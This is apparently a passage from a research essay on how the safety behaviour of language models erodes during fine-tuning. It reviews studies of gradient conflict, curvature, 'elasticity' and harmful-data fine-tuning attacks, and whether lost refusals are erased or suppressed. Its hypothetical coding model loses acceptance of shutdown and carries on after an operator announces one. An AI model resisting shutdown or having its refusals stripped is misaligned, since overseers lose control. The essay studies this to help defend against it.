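One possibility is that the new examples pull directly against safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare the gradient of the user's task loss with the gradient of a loss on safety examples. They define a conflict as a negative cosine between the two, which means that the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. In a conflict, a small step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. Their remedy is to subtract the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. If $q$ is the task gradient and $u$ is the safety gradient scaled to length one, the corrected task gradient is

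$$q - (q\cdot u)\,u.$$

The tests used data in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. On average, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning, 23% when safety examples were mixed in, and 4% with the corrected gradient. Accuracy on the user's task barely changed. The method also trains on 100 safety examples and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the subtraction.

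The cosines are better evidence of conflict in attacks than in erosion. The value was −0.16 for entirely harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and 0.02 for harmless data, which indicates no conflict. But Yi and colleagues' default harmless task was labelling film reviews, which did the least damage of the three tasks that Alssum and colleagues tried. An average near zero is also compatible with many individual conflicts. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which presents a later defence, reports a conflict between the two gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, likewise found that safety gradients lie in a few directions and often point against the gradients of useful tasks.

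A safety gradient near zero can mislead in another way, as the two-weight example shows. At $(1, 0)$ the safety output is already correct, so the safety loss has no gradient and no conflict can be detected. Yet the next training step makes that output wrong. Halfway through the step, at $(0.82, -0.24)$, the cosine between the task and safety gradients is −0.6. A model that refuses almost perfectly could also appear free of conflict at the start of training.

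Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ran a much larger test on ordinary data. They computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open dataset for post-training, and removed the 20% that best matched the gradients of unsafe answers. They tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. Training on the remaining examples cut the attack's success by up to 22%. The models kept most of their abilities and sometimes improved. The removed examples included failed tool calls and plain coding tasks, which would both be common in the coding run.

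Reddy and colleagues also found that gradients can link material with no visible connection. They took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and compared the gradients of their harmful answers to non-coding questions with the gradients of individual code examples. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, against 50% expected by chance. The result shows that updates from code can point towards behaviour unrelated to code, although insecure code is not harmless data.

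On this account, a value is at risk if the new data conflict with it, however much training it once received. Rare use matters only because the new data then contain no examples that reinforce the value. Conflict can't be the only cause, since Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that low-conflict examples did about as much damage as high-conflict ones.

### How an orthogonal update bends towards safety

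Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for damage from updates that start out orthogonal to safety. They treat a safety behaviour as a skill with a set of ideal answers, and measure its loss, $\Delta u$, by the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. They assume that the aligned model, with weights $\theta^*$, already matches the ideal answers perfectly. A small change $\Delta\theta$ then costs approximately

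$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the curvature of the safety loss in each direction. Elastic weight consolidation uses a simpler version with one value per weight. A small change to the weights does a lot of damage in a direction where the loss curves sharply and almost none where it is flat.

Training follows the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss, but this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps,

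$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss and $O(t^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $t^3$. The first term may have no component in the sharp directions, but the second can still have one.

A small example shows how the training path bends. Let $a$ be the change in a weight that safety depends on and $b$ the change in a weight that it doesn't, and let the new task's loss be $-b + ab$. Both start at zero, where the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so training at first moves only $b$. Once $b$ is positive, lowering $a$ also lowers the loss. After a short training time $t$, $b$ is about $t$ and $a$ is about $-t^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac12a^2$, it is about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

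The general law rests on what Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend on a few sharp directions, the initial gradient must be nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the new task must bend the path into them. If $P$ is the projection onto the sharp directions, the strength of the bend is at least

$$\gamma \le \|F^{1/2}P\,Hg\|.$$

The movement into the sharp directions, weighted by their curvature, then grows as $\gamma t^2/2$. The safety loss is half the square of this movement, so it grows as $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

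Fourth-power growth is slow at first, so the law fits a delayed collapse better than the sudden collapse Springer and colleagues use it to explain. An update that overlaps with safety from the start does more damage early on, because its damage grows as $t^2$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw a delayed collapse in Qwen3-8B, but their Llama model declined more steadily, which the law does not fit.

The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss is a term in $t^4$ minus a remainder of order $t^3$. For small enough $t$, the remainder can exceed the $t^4$ term, so the bound may be negative in the range where the law is meant to apply. The law holds in the small example above, which has no remainder, but the general case needs a tighter argument. The claim that damage is inevitable also assumes that the bend exists. Springer and colleagues don't measure $\gamma$ in a language model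 because they found that doing so required too much computation.

To test other parts of the account, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions did hold most of the curvature. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sharp directions. When they trained all the weights, harmful answers and bad financial or medical advice produced more overlap than the harmless sets. But the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects did not produce unusually high overlap, although they did great damage. Low overlap does not guarantee safety either. After training on 100 maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on the 1-to-5 scale, not far below the 3.78 it reached after training on bad financial advice.

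With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, overlap no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix from the original model would miss. This is a serious limit because many of the erosion experiments used LoRA. They also didn't test whether the safety loss grew as the fourth power of time.

On this account, values are lost because of their position in the network. A value is fragile if it depends on sharp directions that training on the new task happens to bend towards, regardless of what the value concerns or how much data the model first learned it from. Two other sets of measurements make it less clear that safety's position is especially exposed.

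Guo and colleagues confirmed that the curvature for refusals is concentrated, with 49% of it in the leading directions, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. But safety training had made those directions about a hundred times flatter in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for the science questions. Some of the curvature may therefore appear along with the damage instead of causing it. Measured curvature may also reflect confidence, because it is low when a model is almost certain to refuse and so has small gradients on refusals.

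Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety and found none in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then kept only the part of later updates that lay along them. Compared with keeping random directions, this made harmful training more harmful and maths training more effective. When they instead removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Because they defined the directions by weight changes rather than the Fisher matrix, the result doesn't refute the Alignment Instability Condition. But it suggests that the sensitive parts of a network support many abilities at once, which would put some of those abilities at risk too.

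### Elasticity and the weight of past data

Conflict and curvature give no special protection to what a model learned in pretraining. But Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the amount of past data matters, and that fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory treats training as data compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gave probability $p$, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. Better predictions make the code shorter, so lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training data more tightly. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress several datasets together, fitting the largest one well shortens the total code most.

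The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, which stands for pretraining, a smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and a still smaller dataset $D_3$ from later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalised compression rates on the first two datasets, which Ji and colleagues read as higher when the model fits the data worse. For large $k$ and small $l$, the theorem states that both rates rise as $l$ grows, and that

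$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, a little further training would disturb the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one, and a larger dataset makes a stiffer spring.

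The proof assumes that one model learns all three datasets together. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually includes none of the pretraining data, and in the two-weight example the amount of earlier training had no effect. So the theorem describes an ideal compressor, and gradient descent may not behave like one. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of possible responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

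The theorem also has a problem with its sign. The paper defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rising rate should mean a shorter code and a better fit. Ji and colleagues read it the opposite way. The claim that alignment gets worse therefore has to rest on their experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, that pretrained models resist alignment and that aligned models rebound from it. To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained later versions to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, and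 others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on a set of questions about truthfulness.

These results are consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but they may have a simpler explanation. The later version has had more fine-tuning and has already passed through the earlier stage. The two directions also use different answers as targets, and one set may be easier to predict.

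In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model arriving near its pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order, so the effect is not specific to good behaviour.

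Larger models rebounded more strongly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed elasticity on the film reviews. This counts somewhat against the idea that spare capacity protects old behaviour. But larger models often learn more from each example, so they may have picked up the opposite behaviour faster.

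Ji and colleagues tested the theory more directly by comparing versions of one small model, TinyLlama, that its developers had saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. More pretraining led to a faster initial decline, as elasticity predicts. They say cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and they leave its exact relation to model size for later work.

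All of these rebound tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they are closer to attacks than to erosion. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same return to pretrained behaviour after harmless training in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 Dolly examples, selecting those with either the largest gradients or medium-sized ones. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients and to 5.8% with the medium-sized ones.

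The large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to the pretrained model's (KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned model's (0.25 against 0.17). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence that harmless data can cause some return to pretrained behaviour. It is less certain whether the updates point back towards the pretrained weights. Bach and colleagues found modest correlations in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

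In the two-weight formula, a large gradient corresponds to a large error on the new example. Bach and colleagues' large-gradient examples mostly required short answers from models that tend to give long ones, so we would expect large errors. Film-review labels are also short answers, but training on them did little damage in Alssum and colleagues' runs, which suggests that a large error is not enough to cause damage without the overlap.

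### Which values would go first

According to the elasticity explanation, a model loses behaviours that made up a small share of its past training data. The model in the running example would therefore be more likely to lose shutdown acceptance than refusals, because it was trained on fewer examples of shutdown acceptance, and least likely to lose Portuguese. The gradient conflict explanation predicts much the same order, but because training on coding tasks weakens shutdown acceptance and doesn't affect Portuguese. Finding that shutdown acceptance disappeared first would therefore not show which explanation is right.

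These explanations lead to different predictions about other values. Suppose the developer had also taught the model concern for animals from a few hundred examples. Coding tasks hardly conflict with that concern, so it should survive if conflict is the main cause of erosion and fade if elasticity is. Now consider a reluctance to cheat that the model absorbed from vast amounts of pretraining text. Elasticity would protect it, but a coding run whose tests reward cheating would conflict with it directly. If position in the network matters most, the developer couldn't predict whether a value would survive from its subject or the amount of data behind it, and would have to measure the relevant curvature.

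In all of these accounts, a value is lost only if something else disturbs it, and rare use means that the disturbance goes uncorrected. The accounts support the premise that training can change behaviour it does not exercise, but only elasticity gives a general reason to expect values learned late and with little training to fade before other unused abilities.

Even that reason is uncertain, because the spring comparison and the rebound experiment conflict. If a larger dataset makes a stiffer spring, more safety training should make safety harder to dislodge. In the rebound experiment, safety fell faster and further after more safety training. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model having moved further from its pretrained behaviour, but they then trained the model on unsafe answers. Repeating the experiment with coding tasks instead would show whether a developer can protect shutdown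 acceptance by training the model on more examples of it.

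## Whether lost safety behaviour is erased or suppressed

A model that answers harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning may have lost whatever made it refuse, or may still have it without acting on it. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases. Guo and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to do so. They used harmless data to break several models' refusals, examined the models' internal states, and then tried to restore the refusals.

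The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, with extra training on 256 safety examples, and with extra training on about 10,000. Training on these examples, which paired harmful requests with explicit refusals, reduced the attack success rate to 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on between 100 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly.

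After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Llama model answered 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. The rate reached 85.7% for the version trained on 256 extra safety examples and 59.6% for the version trained on 10,000. The Qwen versions ended between 63.6% and 72.4%. Increasing the extra safety examples from 256 to 10,000 therefore protected Llama somewhat but barely protected Qwen.

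Pruning can't work this fast. The run made 25 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, so with a typical weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight would have shrunk by about 0.01%. Pruning should also increase with more training, but after 5,000 examples the released Llama model answered 71.2% of harmful requests, slightly less than after 100 examples.

### Whether refusals fade before other abilities

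Premise 2 is that rarely used values are lost sooner than other unused abilities. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles. They then trained these copies on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's score fell from 90.9 to 77.4 on SciQ and from 46.2 to 39.8 on MUSE-News. Qwen's scores fell less, from 96.1 to 91.4 on SciQ and from 39.4 to 37.9 on MUSE-News.

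These losses are much smaller than the collapse in refusals, but Llama already scored 92.6 on SciQ before the extra training, so most of that ability came from earlier training. Qwen's news knowledge is a fairer comparison because the extra training had raised its score by 7.3 points, of which the Alpaca run removed only 1.5.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild, but that is hard to accept for Llama given its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

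| Training of the released Llama model on Alpaca | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights damaged much more than safety. LoRA, which confines the updates to small added matrices, did not harm refusals at 100 examples, so their collapse in the run that trained all the weights depended heavily on the training method. The best evidence for premise 2 is the LoRA run on 5,000 examples, where the model lost much of its refusal behaviour but kept nearly all of its exam ability. But training on Alpaca rewards compliance and does not work against exam knowledge, so disuse may not have caused the loss of refusals.

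Avoiding examples that conflict with safety helped only partly. Guo and colleagues used He and colleagues' method to rank Alpaca examples by how much they conflict with safety, then trained the released Llama model on the 100 with the least conflict. The model answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. For the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, low-conflict examples chosen by a second ranking method did more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%).

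### What remains inside the network

Cao and colleagues looked for surviving safety information in their 138 fine-tuned models with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, with weights chosen so that the sum separates two kinds of input, here harmful and harmless requests. The researchers fitted the probes on each chat model before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards. They measured the separation as

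$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average probe score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores.

They measured this at two points in the text. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, against 87% for models whose refusals held up.

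One example is a request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for tools that scrape email addresses. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the score at the end of this request rose from 0.84 to 0.90 after training on Alpaca. But the score just before the answer fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model supplied a list of tools.

Some of the change just before the answer is unrelated to safety, since a probe for the length of the request also lost separation there. When Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the models with weakened refusals, the probes recovered 67% of the original separation, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly weakened it. At the end of the request, these models also kept less separation on requests from unfamiliar sources, with a median of 84%.

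A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Its presence also doesn't show that a value has survived, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Fine-tuning could therefore destroy everything that safety training added and still leave this distinction intact.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, offer some evidence on what safety training adds. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and applied it to the chat version. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model to approximate the direction in its activations that controls refusal. Removing this approximate direction cut the share of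 safe answers from 100% to about 10%.

Only 5 of those 64 features were also among the 64 that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features switch on, which they call feature drift. But the cosine between the approximate and true directions was only 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the true direction's squared length unexplained, so chat training may also have created something new. Galichin and colleagues didn't study the loss of safety, but if safety training mainly connects existing features to refusal, its effect depends on whether that connection survives.

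Guo and colleagues tested this with a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. If $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the resulting score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ for request $x$, the refusal margin is

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(x)_t,$$

where $R$ is a set of words that begin refusals and $C$ a set that begin compliant answers. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the margin became positive in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. At least part of the connection to refusal had survived, and a stronger signal outweighed it.

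Guo and colleagues then copied internal states from the original model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They take this as evidence that the last layer causes the change, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a normalisation and the output step come after that layer. Copying its state should therefore reproduce nearly all of the original model's output, wherever the damage lies.

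Patches at earlier layers restored less of the margin, which suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model no longer turned the original state into a refusal. The curvature measurements also suggest damage in the late layers, because refusals became more sensitive to weight changes in part of the last layer and less sensitive to changes in the middle layers. But Cao and colleagues detected the weakening halfway through the network in five of eight models, so the damage probably isn't confined to the late layers.

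### Bringing refusals back

Refusals returned with very little training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues also started the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000.

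They argue that the model learns nothing about safety from a fixed phrase, so the relevant representations must have survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same effect in models without safety training. Starting the Llama-2-7B base model's answers with "I apologize" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 14.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. Pretraining text contains many apologies followed by a refusal, and a model that continues this pattern will look safe.

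The difference between Guo and colleagues' two Llama versions is harder to explain this way. Both received the same harmless training and the same kind of phrase, yet the phrase removed about 96% of the harmful answers from the version with more safety training and about 59% from the other. This suggests that something from the additional safety training survived the harmless training.

Guo and colleagues don't report whether the models repaired with safety examples still answered harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also reach 0%. Exam ability did not return with the refusals. After 50 safety examples, the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples scored 28.1% on MMLU, up from 27.6%. Exam ability may have been erased while refusals were only suppressed, or it may not have returned because the repair data contained refusals and no exam questions. In the second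 case, a few exam questions might have restored it too.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations. They then needed only one example to restore the lost safety behaviour. The example was a short refusal to a question about bypassing security checks, and they trained the models on it ten times.

| Model | Before summarisation training | After it | After one safety example |
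|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The figures are attack success rates. The models kept their new summarising skill almost unchanged, so they are unlikely to have been refusing every request. Each model returned to slightly below its earlier rate. The single example contained no information about how often Mistral used to answer harmful requests, so Mistral's return to near its old rate is modest evidence that the old disposition was still there. But the rates could also reflect how easily each model learns to refuse. When Zhang, He and colleagues applied a stronger correction along the safety gradient, models began to reject harmless requests.

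### What quick relearning can show

Quick relearning of safety behaviour is evidence of suppression only if a comparable model without safety training learns that behaviour more slowly. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang, He and colleagues report making that comparison.

A better test would retrain the model on material that doesn't contain the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. They retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it was still 96% at the end of the training on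 new people. The retraining questions didn't contain the birthdays and employers that the test asked for, so the model must have kept them.

However, the model had learned those facts in pretraining, and what it lost was the later-trained habit of producing them when asked, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment. This habit resembles the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Their result is therefore strong evidence that knowledge survives, but much weaker evidence that the link does. They also reported that safety recovered from 0% to about 99% with ten refusals, after an attack that trained Llama-2 to be absolutely obedient, but this result lacks the same control as the other recoveries.

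To apply this method to values, a developer could teach a model a safety policy with many arbitrary details, weaken the policy through harmless training, and then retrain the model on half of the details. If the model also recovered the other half, the policy must have survived, because neither pretraining nor the retraining data could have supplied those details.

Models can also relearn abilities that were erased rather than suppressed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text, then set to zero the weights of the half of its neurons most closely tied to place names. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1, and two passes over the training data brought it back to 0.915. The original training took three passes, so relearning was not much faster than learning the task the first time.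 Recovering refusal from ten examples is much quicker in absolute terms, but refusing is also much simpler to learn.

Research on deliberately removing knowledge from models also suggests that lost safety behaviour is suppressed rather than erased. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if relearning almost restores the original performance, and concludes that irreversible forgetting is hard to achieve without damaging other knowledge. If erasing something cleanly is hard even when that is the goal, 25 updates on everyday questions are unlikely to erase safety behaviour.

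### Recovery without relearning

Restoring a behaviour without training on it avoids the problem of relearning. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. On this account, the model still has an apparently forgotten ability but doesn't apply it because it has misjudged the task. Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). If the same is true of refusals, Alpaca training would make the model treat a harmful request as one more instruction to carry out.

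Palit and colleagues found an even clearer case, in which forgetting partly reversed. They trained a small network on invented biographies, then on facts about new people, with answers drawn from a different set of cities and employers. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered somewhat as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The network never saw the old facts again, so the recovery must have come from information it still held.

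They explain the collapse with a simplified model. Every question about a hometown has something in common with every other, so learning new hometowns moves the internal states for all the old ones in the same direction. If $h_a$ is the state for an old fact, then approximately

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where the dot means change over training time, $\alpha$ is the strength of the structure that the questions share, and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. The old states therefore keep their positions relative to one another, but the shift favours the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted it, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which accumulate and cause lasting loss.

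They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored much of the lost recall, while removing a random direction had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, further training never brought the old facts back, but removing the single direction restored most of them. A suppressed ability can therefore stay suppressed as long as the new training continues.

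Refusals don't follow this pattern exactly. In Cao and colleagues' models, some harmful requests moved much further than others, so a shift common to all requests can't explain the whole change. But the same edit would still be a useful test on a model that has stopped refusing, because it uses no new examples of refusal.

### When a suppressed value matters

Suppression explains the loss of refusals in short fine-tuning runs better than erasure does. Refusals disappear too quickly for pruning to be the cause, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and part of the signal for refusal still appears inside the network. This is evidence against premise 3, at least for refusals. The evidence is weaker on how much of the safety training itself survives, because much of what a model needs to refuse comes from pretraining.

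Whether safety behaviour is erased or suppressed may not matter to the people a model affects. A model that internally registers a nerve agent request as harmful but answers it anyway is as dangerous as one that doesn't register the harm. Similarly, the coding model in the running example could retain the information that its operator has announced a shutdown and still carry on with the job.

The difference matters more to the developer. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor fitted to the original chat model can still flag harmful requests after fine-tuning, even if the model answers them. A few examples may also repair the behaviour, which is one reason to keep refusals in the training mix. Both remedies require someone to know which behaviour to check. Developers routinely test refusals, but they could fail to notice that a model has become less willing to accept shutdown until an operator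 needs to shut it down.

Longer training could also erase safety behaviour that shorter training only suppresses. Guo and colleagues stopped at 5,000 examples and Cao and colleagues at 1,600, and neither group used reinforcement learning for the later training. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, changes to individual facts kept building up after the initial collapse had reversed. If values behave similarly, a long coding run could gradually erase them.

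## Whether training prunes the unused branches of a rule

Pruning is too slow to explain refusals that collapse within 25 updates, but it could still matter in long runs. It is the only proposed mechanism in which disuse itself erodes the behaviour. Weight decay could shrink the weights that only the unused behaviour needs, or training could replace a rule with several branches, such as "keep working unless the operator announces a shutdown", with a simpler rule that drops the unused branch.

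### The half-life of an idle weight

Weight decay multiplies an idle weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so the weight halves every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, the half-life is about 693,000 steps at the fine-tuning learning rate of $\eta = 0.00001$ and about 23,000 steps at the pretraining rate of $\eta = 0.0003$.

Many fine-tuning recipes decay the weights even less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives about 0.05 as the usual weight-decay coefficient in the fine-tuning literature, and tuning the coefficient made little difference to the loss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) put the open model OLMo 2 1B through post-training, with no weight decay in 13,466 updates of supervised fine-tuning and a coefficient of 0.01 in the reinforcement learning stages, which ran for 2,604 steps each. At a learning rate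 of 0.00001, each reinforcement learning stage would shrink an idle weight by less than 0.03%.

The half-life formula depends on how weight decay is defined. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that the standard AdamW in the software library PyTorch multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, while "independent" weight decay does not. With independent weight decay, the half-life is $\ln 2$ divided by the coefficient alone. A PyTorch coefficient of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.0003 equals an independent coefficient of 0.00003.

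The learning rate also changes during training, so the exact shrinkage is a product over all the steps, $\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda)$. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found released models in which this product had shrunk some weights almost to zero. A language model's input table holds one row of numbers for each token. If the model keeps a separate output table, the input row of a token that never appears in the training text gets no gradient and only decays. In the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, 250 such rows had shrunk to a length of about $3\times10^{-12}$ after 1.22 million steps, whereas the rows of tokens that did appear in a sample of the training data had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. The difference is about 38 halvings, compared with the roughly 70 that would have occurred if the learning rate had stayed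 at its peak of 0.0004 throughout.

The researchers also trained small networks on text that left out 500 tokens. After 3,000 steps at a high learning rate, the input-table rows for those tokens had shrunk to about 41% of their original length, which matched the formula to five significant digits. Turning off weight decay for the input table prevented the shrinkage.

This is pruning through disuse, but it is a special case. The rows had never learned anything, so the model lost no ability when they decayed. Each row also serves only one token, whereas refusals depend on weights that other behaviours use too. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions in the weights that affect only safety. Gradients from other tasks continue to update these shared weights and can counteract the decay.

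In the output table, which gives each token a score, 92% of the 979 tokens with near-zero input rows still had rows of fairly normal length. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next, so an unseen token's output row gets a gradient at every step. Training on data that never mention an unused behaviour can likewise update it, as long as the behaviour competes with the outputs being rewarded.

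### Rare use and very long runs

A value that training seldom exercises is less at risk than a token that training never shows. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained small language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the average loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. With every distinct token counted equally, which gives rare tokens much more influence, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. So the damage fell mainly on rare tokens, and most of it was not visible in the usual average. At the normal coefficient of 0.1, however, the equally weighted loss rose only to 0.070, and accuracy hardly changed even at 1.

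Individual training examples may fade in a similar way. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared how well OLMo 2 models predicted text they had trained on and text they had not. The advantage on training text was smaller in models pretrained with more weight decay, which suggests that those models retained less of the specific texts.

Weight decay can shrink an idle weight much more in a very long run. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) looked for the decay timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ that gives the lowest pretraining loss. With one training token per parameter, the best timescale was about as long as the whole run. With 1,000 tokens per parameter, it was about 1% of the run. Their learning rate warms up and then falls linearly to zero, so an idle weight would keep about 60% of its value over the first run but would halve about 70 times over the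 second.

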